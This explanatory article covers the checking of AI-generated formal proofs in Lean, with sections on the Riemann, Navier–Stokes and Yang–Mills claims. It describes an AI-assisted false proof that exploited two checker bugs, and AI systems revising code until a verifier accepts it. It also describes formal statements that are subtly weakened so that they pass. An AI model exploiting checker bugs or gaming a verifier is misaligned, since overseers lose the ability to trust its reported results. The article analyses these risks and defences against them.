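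### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The best reason to doubt the result comes from a Lean proof about another problem, the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception, but on 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that one exists. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

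The proof was worthless. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on part of a complicated kind of definition. The old nanoda did check that part, but it didn't verify a name in a different kind of expression. The false proof got past both programs by using an expression that the old nanoda would accept in the part where Lean skipped the check.

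Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Any statement can be derived from "False", so the same bug could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation.

Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against honest mistakes, but less well against a source that can search for a file that exploits both bugs. De Moura says Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI system had seen the report of the bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. A 17-million-line proof from a more capable system would have many places to hide something similar.

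Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, blames Lean's design. He argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that its kernel contains too much. Systems such as HOL Light keep only a handful of basic rules in the kernel and derive the complicated kinds of definition from them outside it, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

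That second criticism soon weakened. De Moura's team repaired the bug within an hour of the report, and an OpenAI system then searched Lean's kernel for more bugs. It found several, and nanoda caught every one. The first criticism still applies, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

Nobody has shown that an AI system would cheat this way on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless asked to. This is mildly reassuring, but his observation covers only cases that people noticed.

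### Checkers with their own proofs

Fixing bugs one at a time doesn't show how many remain. Breitner wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem, and con-leche was the result. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean began including con-leche in October, about a month before the Riemann announcement.

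The proof translates Lean into set theory. Each statement becomes a set, and each proof of the statement becomes an element of that set. "False" becomes the empty set. Breitner proved that everything con-leche accepts has such a translation. A proof of "False" would have to be an element of the empty set, which has no elements, so con-leche can never accept one. The trick from July would therefore fail, however cleverly an AI system disguised it.

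This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel, the program that failed in July, checked con-leche's proof. To exploit this, a cheat would need a flaw in con-leche, a false proof that hides the flaw, and a Riemann file that uses the flaw. Lean's kernel and nanoda would also have to accept that file.

A correct program can still give wrong answers if the compiler, which turns it into machine instructions, has a bug. Con-leche relies on Lean's compiler, so Breitner used AI to translate the program into Rust, a language with its own compiler, and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both checkers give wrong answers. The communities' statement lists con-ron among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, and Breitner counts 36 Lean checkers in all.

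### What a reader still has to trust

Con-leche's guarantee assumes that set theory contains no contradiction. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) states how strong this assumption is. Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains free of contradiction after adding an axiom that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. Bresolin and Mamino also prove that Lean and this extended set theory can prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Mathematicians can express the Riemann hypothesis as such a statement, so Lean can prove or disprove it only if the extended set theory can too.

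The proof shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true as long as Lean's logic is consistent and the checkers worked correctly. If the hypothesis were false, some zero would lie off the line, and a long but finite calculation could confirm it. Lean could in principle do that calculation too, and would then have proved both the hypothesis and its negation, which is impossible in a consistent logic. Few mathematicians expect anyone to find a contradiction in Lean's axioms.

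The remaining assumptions are about compilers, operating systems and processors. A random hardware fault would not repeat on dozens of machines. A design fault in a common processor could, but it would have to make programs with very different code accept a proof they should reject.

The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes this way of producing proofs, objected on the day of the announcement. The *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that no mathematician can confirm the proof "with full certainty". This is true, but it is also true of long proofs that people write and read. Torres describes a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, released the same day, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, but about eight hours after its release, readers using AI models had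 reported problems. The Lean proof has passed a much stricter check than expert reading.

The Association also argues that nobody can reasonably claim to understand the document or to be responsible for it. This complaint is harder to answer because no kernel can resolve it.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by automatically deleting code that the final theorem never uses. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and that the reduced version never compiled. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including whole mathematical theories that Lean's library did not contain.

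Rewriting worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new versions they had produced with Claude. One has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for human readers. The other has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. According to Jay, the original takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, and the shortest version takes one to two hours on a 12-core computer if Mathlib is already installed.

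Rubinstein checked the 76,000-line version the next day. Its theorem statements are identical to Alpöge's, and it depends on the same three axioms. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. He could not use a sandbox on the university's computers, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

The new version also leaves far less room for a hidden trick. At 76,000 lines, it is short enough for a team to read, although each line relies on definitions and theorems elsewhere in Mathlib. Jay scales down Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages to estimate that the new version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Starting from 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because compressed code usually needs more explanation per line.

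### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *After Math* (2026) that "proof" can mean a logical proof, which is a derivation that a machine can check, or an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use elsewhere. They think a genuine proof has to be both. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could construct an enormous derivation without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI systems can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible.

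They apply this to the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. One of their reasons is that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anybody's word for it, since in principle they can check every step themselves. But somebody who runs nanoda on the export relies on a program and a computer, as people do when they multiply the two factors of RSA-896, and not on Alpöge's or Claude's word. This gives them good reason to believe that the theorem is true, but very little idea of why.

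The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". If mathematicians come to understand the argument next year, De Toffoli and Duede could then call it a genuine proof, even though the Lean file would not have changed. The file is already enough for someone deciding whether to believe the hypothesis. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of earlier results were conditional on the hypothesis. That condition is now met, and people can use those results without understanding Alpöge's argument.

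Extending the argument to new problems is harder. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that Buzzard told The Register "we don’t even know why the theorem is true". People do know the proof's outline, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides into three stages. First, the proof establishes an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, and this limit holds throughout stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out. Second, it shows that a zero to the right of the line would eventually be incompatible with that limit. Third, it uses the zeta function's symmetry to rule out zeros to the left as well.

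Mathematicians can follow the last two stages, but the upper limit depends on large parts of modern number theory. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. The 22 November version reduces the upper limit to thirteen hypotheses stated in more familiar language, but it doesn't prove any of them outright and still relies on the Lean code for them.

With earlier computer proofs, by contrast, people understood the strategy but could not be sure of the details. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Their computer went through far too many cases to check by hand. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way shops usually stack oranges. After years of work, his referees were 99% certain that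 the proof was correct.

Formal proofs settled both problems, in 2005 and 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. With the Riemann hypothesis, unlike these two problems, certainty about the details came first, within about a day, and people are still working out the strategy.

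Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, calls this work *digestion*. On 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put the Riemann proof last. In a summer lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao asked mathematicians to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for explaining, refereeing and simplifying the proof, until the theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

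That work has begun. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the mathematician Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

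## Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's 722 papers: does the formal proof match the announcement?

Experts had agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge's proof appeared. Most machine-written results have no formal statement agreed in advance. The AI system that writes the proof usually writes the statement too, and that statement may differ from the claim in the announcement.

Some misstatements are easy to notice. Buzzard's short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it lets a, b and c be zero. As he points out on Xena, Lean accepts the statement but would reject any attempted proof, so an author who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and so doesn't reveal the mistake.

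Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a formal statement that looks like the Goldbach conjecture but doesn't match it. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is 7 + 13. For every even number n from 6 upwards, his formal statement in effect required two odd primes p and q such that p + q − n equals 0. In ordinary arithmetic, this is equivalent to p + q = n. But Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the formal statement for every n. When n is 20, for example, Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0.

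All six kernels in the test accepted the proof. Karazoupis then checked 999,998 values of n with exact arithmetic and found that 3 + 3 equals n only for n = 6. The kernels were still correct, because the formal statement requires only two odd primes whose sum is at most n, which is trivially true. More kernels would not have helped, because each would have checked the same statement.

Someone who knows how Lean subtracts could find this flaw by reading one line. Karazoupis also notes that if the statement and its definitions are right, correct code around a bad step cannot make that step valid. A reader who trusts the kernels can therefore skip the proof, however long, and concentrate on the statement.

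### The 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that an internal model had written. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and adds that none of the three papers came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean code makes a paper more reliable, since more than half of the 722 papers have none.

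About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Writing on Xena, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 250, roughly a third of the release, for which the code could settle the main claim. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet run all the necessary tests on many of these, though he has no reason to expect failures.

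OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. According to Eigner and colleagues, OpenAI also acknowledged in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Paper 194 shows how a reader could go wrong. It claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how irregular a shape is at a point. On a curve, the multiplicity is 1 at a smooth point and 2 where the curve crosses itself. Algebraists describe such points with structures called rings, and Christer Lech conjectured that going from a ring to a larger one of a well-behaved kind cannot lower the multiplicity.

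The paper claims this in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement, but it is not the conjecture. If Lean accepts the code, a reader knows the corollary is true. The conjecture still depends on the written argument, as the results in the three withdrawn papers did.

### An audit of ten earlier results

People have looked more closely at a smaller OpenAI release, ten results from 1 August 2026 with Lean proofs of the main theorems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of these results, at least one for each, and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. This does not establish that all ten written proofs are correct, because the auditors did not work through every proof again. The assessments came from a project in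 which the auditors took part, and three of the ten results had only one assessment.

Their largest reservation concerns a proof about the volumes of convex shapes. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, but another asked for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check independently. The main theorem also has a Lean proof, so people can have good reason to believe it even though the written proof has been only partly checked.

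In another case, the reviewers wrongly objected in an early assessment that a lemma used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which meant "not". The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement claimed in the announcement. Outside evidence can support one of these without supporting the others. For example, OpenAI disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about recovering certain groups from algebras built from them, by constructing an infinite family of counterexamples. A mathematician named Zhou, with some AI assistance, independently found one counterexample pair. This confirms that the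 conjecture is false, but not that OpenAI's infinite family exists.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The same distinctions matter for OpenAI's best-known result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side gives the effects of pressure, viscosity and an external force f, such as gravity. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down.

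OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. The written proof, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, gives the exact theorem. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only within a bounded region and for a limited time, that can take a fluid from rest to unlimited speed by time 1 while the fluid's total kinetic energy stays bounded.

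The proof starts with a flow and calculates the force f needed to produce it, much as physicists can choose a spacetime and calculate what matter it needs. Almost any flow will satisfy the equation if f is defined as whatever is left over when the flow is put into it. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed grows without limit while f stays smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. Whenever the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes about 10 times narrower and 10 times shorter, and the fluid in it moves about 10 times faster. The core's volume therefore falls by a factor of about 1,000, and its kinetic energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, falls by a factor of about 10. Around the core's edge, the leftover force would still become infinite, so OpenAI's model added small pulses to the flow that cancel the infinite part.

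A group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce the Lean version. OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, lists two formal theorems about Navier–Stokes. They correspond to two options in the Clay Institute's official description: C, for unbounded space, and D, for space that repeats periodically. Option C is the claim that for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.

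Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that certifying the proof in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the formal theorem, which matches the official problem. But Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid with no external force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre agreed that OpenAI had settled the official problem, but told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved". Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's kind of blow-up disappears without the force, so the method cannot settle that case.

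Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled. OpenAI had mentioned the force in its announcement and said it did not intend to claim the prize. The loophole, if it was one, had been in a public document since 2000, and no proof checker could have detected it. OpenAI had given different groups of agents different versions of the problem, and such a search tends to solve the easiest version first.

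### Two proofs of one theorem

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a different charge in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. They show how this can happen with a small theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the original expression gives 1. When a user asked ChatGPT to put this proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, although the written proof was still wrong.

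Developers often let an AI system revise its code until Lean accepts it. This rewards the system for repairing or replacing a bad argument in the code, even if nobody corrects the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues document two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the size of an equation's solution in terms of the input's derivatives. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses m + 5, so the Lean result is weaker.

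The paper's figure of m + 4 bounded derivatives is easy to check. The proof splits the input into waves, and with that many derivatives, a wave of frequency k has a size of at most about 1/k^(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply this by k, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by k^m, so each wave contributes at most about 1/k³. In two dimensions, these contributions have a finite sum. The Lean proof instead uses contributions of 1/k⁴, which require one more derivative. This doesn't affect the final theorem, because the functions involved are smooth, meaning they have derivatives of every order.

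The other mismatch is in a bound on pressure that helps show two solutions must be the same. The Lean code proves a different bound by a different method and does not use a published theorem that the paper cites.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. Their charge is accurate, but it concerns whether the check follows the author's reasoning, which Eigner and colleagues call argument fidelity. Someone who only wants to know if the equations can break down needs only statement fidelity, which means that the check establishes the author's claim. That is not enough for a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives, because the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined do not support that version.

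OpenAI described its code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper, which is a weaker claim than saying it formalizes the paper's proofs. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the criticism. Eigner and colleagues accept the criticism and based their own auditing method on it.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to make the problem hopeless. It concerns definitions of things that may not exist. Suppose an equation contains a number n and some unknowns, and let N be the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. If r = 1/(N + 1), then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1 by trivial algebra, but this claim makes sense only if N exists.

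For the equation x + y − n = 0, N does not exist, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. Lean can still accept a translation, because its library defines the smallest element of an empty set as 0. This makes r equal to 1, and the claim becomes 4 = 4.

The theorem covers polynomial equations with at least nine unknowns. No program can decide whether N exists for every such equation, even if it could tell whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. The task gets harder without limit as the definitions get more elaborate. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem".

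That conclusion applies to a single program that has to handle infinitely many definitions. It does not prevent anyone from checking a particular definition, and one line of algebra was enough for x + y − n. A particular definition can still be hard to check. For example, there is a "smallest even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes" only if the Goldbach conjecture is false. A reader who cannot settle the conjecture can still see that the definition assumes something unproved, and refuse to accept it. The theorem therefore does not stop people from checking the official Navier–Stokes statement. Neither of the two mismatches in OpenAI's proof came from a definition of this kind.

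There is better evidence that translation goes wrong in practice. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Meta announced in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. It reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy, a reader on the Lean community's forum, could not find any of these without a fatal error.

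### Statements that need thousands of lines

Reading the statement is a good check when the statement is short. Stating the Hodge conjecture, which is about shapes defined by polynomial equations, requires concepts that Mathlib does not yet contain. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version of the statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

The classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence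 that the statement is right.

The proof is evidence against only one kind of error in the definitions. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still succeed. The Hodge file contains only a statement, so it lacks even this evidence.

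A theorem about a time machine could fail in the same way. If its definition of ordinary matter relied on only one observer's measurement of energy, the theorem might cover machines that need negative energy. OpenAI's first formal statement about quantum Yang–Mills theory was also too weak.

### Checking the statement

One remedy is to build statements from definitions that experts have already checked. Mathlib's contributors review each definition before it enters the library, so later readers do not have to check it again. This review takes experts' time, and Bastounis and colleagues warn that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything that depends on it.

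Another remedy is the separate challenge file that checkers used for the Riemann proof. It helps only if someone other than the prover writes it, or at least reads it. OpenAI supplied challenge files for Navier–Stokes, and the challenge file for the Lech paper contains Corollary 5.4. Karazoupis ran the same kind of comparison on his Goldbach proof, which passed because he had chosen the misleading statement himself.

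Eigner and colleagues propose an audit for this gap, which they wrote as instructions for an AI agent. It begins with a record of the claim in the author's own words, which nobody may change without human approval. The agent then follows nine steps:

1. Take the fixed claim as the target.
2. Extract the claims from the source again.
3. Record which piece of code checks each claim, and how.
4. Run mechanical checks for gaps, extra axioms and default values, such as the 0 for an empty set.
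5. Translate the code literally back into words.
6. Change one assumption or number at a time and run the check again.
7. Compare the new record with the one from the original check.
8. Log every mismatch.
9. Propose a verdict for each claim.

The misleading Goldbach statement should fail at steps 5 and 6. Its literal translation requires two odd primes whose sum is *at most* n. For step 6, an auditor could replace n with n + 1. Two odd primes can never add up to n + 1, which is odd because n is even, but 3 and 3 would still pass, so the statement cannot be checking that the primes add up to the given number.

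The possible verdicts are "faithful", "proof changed", "statement changed", "undecided" and "not proven". By these definitions, the Goldbach statement would count as "statement changed" and the Navier–Stokes theorem as "proof changed". Because "undecided" is allowed, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, since it rules out only a program that always gives a correct answer. People set the claims beforehand, choose between readings of ambiguous wording, decide what to do about each mismatch, and confirm the record of who did what.

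Eigner and colleagues demonstrated their wider method on only two claims, so nobody knows how often it would catch a subtle error. An AI auditor could also misread the code in step 5 the same way the system that wrote it did, and Meta's textbooks are a reason to take that risk seriously. A person should therefore at least read the final statements. At two hours each, an expert would need about 15 working weeks to read those for all 290 theorems with Lean code, though a statement with thousands of lines of definitions would take much longer than two hours.

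## Quantum Yang–Mills theory: a physics claim before an expert committee

Reading a formal statement helps only people who can recognise what it describes. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the kind of theory physicists use to describe the nuclear forces. Few people know the subject well enough to tell whether a set of definitions describes that theory or a simpler related one. OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists instead of publishing it, so for the next two weeks everyone else could only judge how far to trust the physicists.

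### What the theory describes

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published the theory in 1954. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that versions of the theory describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces, but not gravity, the fourth fundamental force.

DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) uses clocks to explain the idea. If every city moved its clocks forward by an hour, the time difference between Beijing and Tokyo would not change, but if each city moved its clocks by a different amount, a traveller would need a record of the shifts. In physics, each clock represents an internal setting of a quantum field at a point in spacetime, and the record represents another field, which carries the force.

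In electromagnetism the setting is like a single clock hand, so the order of two adjustments doesn't matter. Yang and Mills allowed settings more like the orientation of a book. Turning a book about a vertical axis and then a horizontal one leaves it in a different position from making the same turns in reverse. The strength of the field in their theory is

Fμν = ∂μAν − ∂νAμ + [Aμ, Aν]

Here A is the field that stores the record, and μ and ν label directions in spacetime. The bracket stands for AμAν − AνAμ, which is zero when the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as in electromagnetism. This is why two beams of light pass through each other almost undisturbed. The bracket is not zero for the strong nuclear force, so the particles that carry that force, called *gluons*, act on one another.

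### What it means for the theory to exist

Physicists have used the theory for decades with approximations and computer simulations. But as 4gravitons explains, they lacked a set of axioms that defined the exact theory and that someone had proved to make sense.

The difficulty is that continuous spacetime has infinitely many points. Physicists make predictions by taking a weighted average over every possible arrangement of the field, and nobody knew how to define that average for this theory in continuous spacetime. Simulations use a grid instead. A four-dimensional grid with ten points along each side has 10,000 points, and halving the spacing raises that to 160,000. One way to prove that the theory exists is to show that the predictions approach definite limits as the spacing shrinks to zero, and that these limits satisfy the axioms. The axioms require, for example, that no direction in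 spacetime is special and that no probability is negative.

Existence is half of another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The other half is the *mass gap*, the requirement that the lightest particle in the theory have a mass above zero. The original equations seem to imply the opposite, because their waves travel at the speed of light, as waves of massless particles do. According to DoNews, Yang recalled at 96 that this was the flaw in the 1954 paper, which implied charged, massless particles that nobody had ever seen. Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier but left them unpublished for that reason.

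Simulations suggest that gluons bind into particles nearly twice as heavy as a proton, which would give the theory without quarks a mass gap. But OpenAI did not claim to have proved that the gap exists, and that half of the problem was still open in late November.

### The committee's work

OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds". According to DoNews, the shepherds had to understand the proof, verify it, explain it in readable form, check its citations and decide how to release it.

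David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) chaired the Yang–Mills committee. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes a wider task than checking one theorem, because OpenAI's claims also covered quantum chromodynamics (the full theory of the strong force, including quarks) and "completions of the Standard Model", which would extend the current theory of particles to much smaller distances.

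The written proof was 1,147 pages long. On 27 October, the committee declined to publish it before checking it, despite an appeal from mathematicians (Lausson, 2026, *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*).

*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives the committee's second statement, dated 3 November. The committee said it was concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. It was checking that the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the code agreed with the written argument. It also attached a list of rules and promised a full day's notice before releasing any material.

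Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the Lean proof would come out before the 1,147 pages. On 9 November the committee announced a release for the next day. Lausson (2026) noted in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that part of the proof was still missing.

### A theorem that was slightly too weak

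The committee reported its main finding on 25 November, in a fourth statement with the same title. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI's formal theorem was "initially a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, March 2026), co-written by a member of the committee, shows how such a theorem could be too weak. The paper uses Lean to construct a much simpler quantum field theory in four dimensions and prove that it satisfies a standard set of axioms. The theory is *free*, which means that its particles pass through one another without any effect. So a theorem that said only "there is a four-dimensional theory that satisfies these axioms" would be true but would have nothing to do with gluons. OpenAI's theorem was presumably much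 closer to the target, since the committee called it only "a bit" too weak, but a stronger test has to rule out irrelevant theories of this general kind.

The committee did not describe its tests in the fourth statement. However, Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten wrote the official description of the prize problem in 2000, and it includes requirements that a free theory could not meet. The new theory must contain quantum versions of quantities built from F, the field strength in the formula above. Its behaviour at short distances must also match *asymptotic freedom*, the discovery for which Gross shared a Nobel Prize in 2004. Asymptotic freedom means that the force becomes weaker as particles meet at higher energies, which probe shorter distances. For the strong force without quarks, its strength at a high energy E is approximately

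α = 2π / (11 ln(E/Λ))

where Λ is a fixed reference energy. When E is 100 times Λ, α is about 0.12. When E is 10,000 times Λ, it is about 0.06. In a free theory it would be zero at both energies. The number 11 depends on how the gluons act on one another, and for the smaller symmetry that Yang and Mills used in 1954 it would be 22/3. A proof that the constructed theory weakens at exactly this rate would therefore be good evidence that it is the right theory, with the right symmetry.

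It helps that the committee wrote its tests after the submission arrived, because the AI system could not have chosen a construction to fit them. It could still have guessed some of them from the official description.

Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) says that the 1,147-page proof has passed review, which is more than the committee claimed. The committee reported on OpenAI's first submission after checking mainly the Lean proof for the pure theory. On 25 November it also released the rest of the material it held, including written proofs, and marked all of it as unassessed. There is therefore good reason to believe the existence theorem for pure Yang–Mills theory, but much less reason to believe OpenAI's claims about quarks and the Standard Model.

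### Credit, and the argument about secrecy

The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. The fourth statement did not name that work. 4gravitons mentions a rival effort by Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who were also using AI and had posted unfinished work online, but according to OpenAI's rough timeline, its own result came before that posting.

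Failing to credit earlier work properly is unfair and makes a proof harder to check. If checkers know which steps come from published work, they can consult the people who did it and concentrate on the new steps.

The argument about secrecy was more heated. Mathematicians wanted to see the proof at once, and they had a good case, because nobody outside the committee could look for mistakes, compare the proof with their own work or build on it. When Alpöge published his Riemann proof later in November, dozens of people checked it within a day.

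The committee replied that for a problem like Yang–Mills, checking whether a proof is valid is the easy part, since a computer can do it, and that finding out whether the theorem matches the announcement takes longer. It argued for a short, fixed delay so that readers would receive the material together with an account of what it establishes. It compared this to the few days that moderators hold new papers on the website where physicists post them. It also wanted a policy it could apply to anyone with an unexpected claim, not only OpenAI.

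But the committee conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It asked for an open discussion among physicists, preferably under a professional society, and said that until then it would not delay any release. The release of 25 November followed from this decision and included the problems the committee already knew about.

The theorem's weakness is a reason for some delay, because a reader who saw that Lean had accepted the theorem might have thought it proved more than it did. But it does not show that the checking had to be secret, since outsiders might have found the weakness sooner. The delay also came too late to prevent a misleading first impression, because OpenAI had already announced the result. Holding back the announcement as well as the proof would have protected readers better.

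### What experiments had already shown

The physical evidence for Yang–Mills theory is much older than the proof. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) explains that most of the mass of a human body comes from the motion and interaction of the particles inside protons and neutrons, and little from the quarks' own masses. Physicists could calculate such effects before the proof, and experiments at the largest accelerators had confirmed the theory's predictions. In 1979, for example, detectors in Hamburg recorded collisions that produced three jets of particles, one of them from a gluon. Later experiments measured the strength of the strong force as roughly 0.3 at energies near 2 GeV and 0.118 near 91 GeV. This decrease agrees with asymptotic freedom once quarks are included.

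A theory can pass such tests without existing in the mathematicians' sense. The quantum theory of electromagnetism predicts the electron's magnetism correctly to about one part in a trillion. Yet many physicists suspect that this theory, taken alone, has no exact version that works at every distance, because its force grows stronger as distances shrink. Pure Yang–Mills theory now has an existence proof, but it describes a universe without quarks, so it cannot describe ours accurately.

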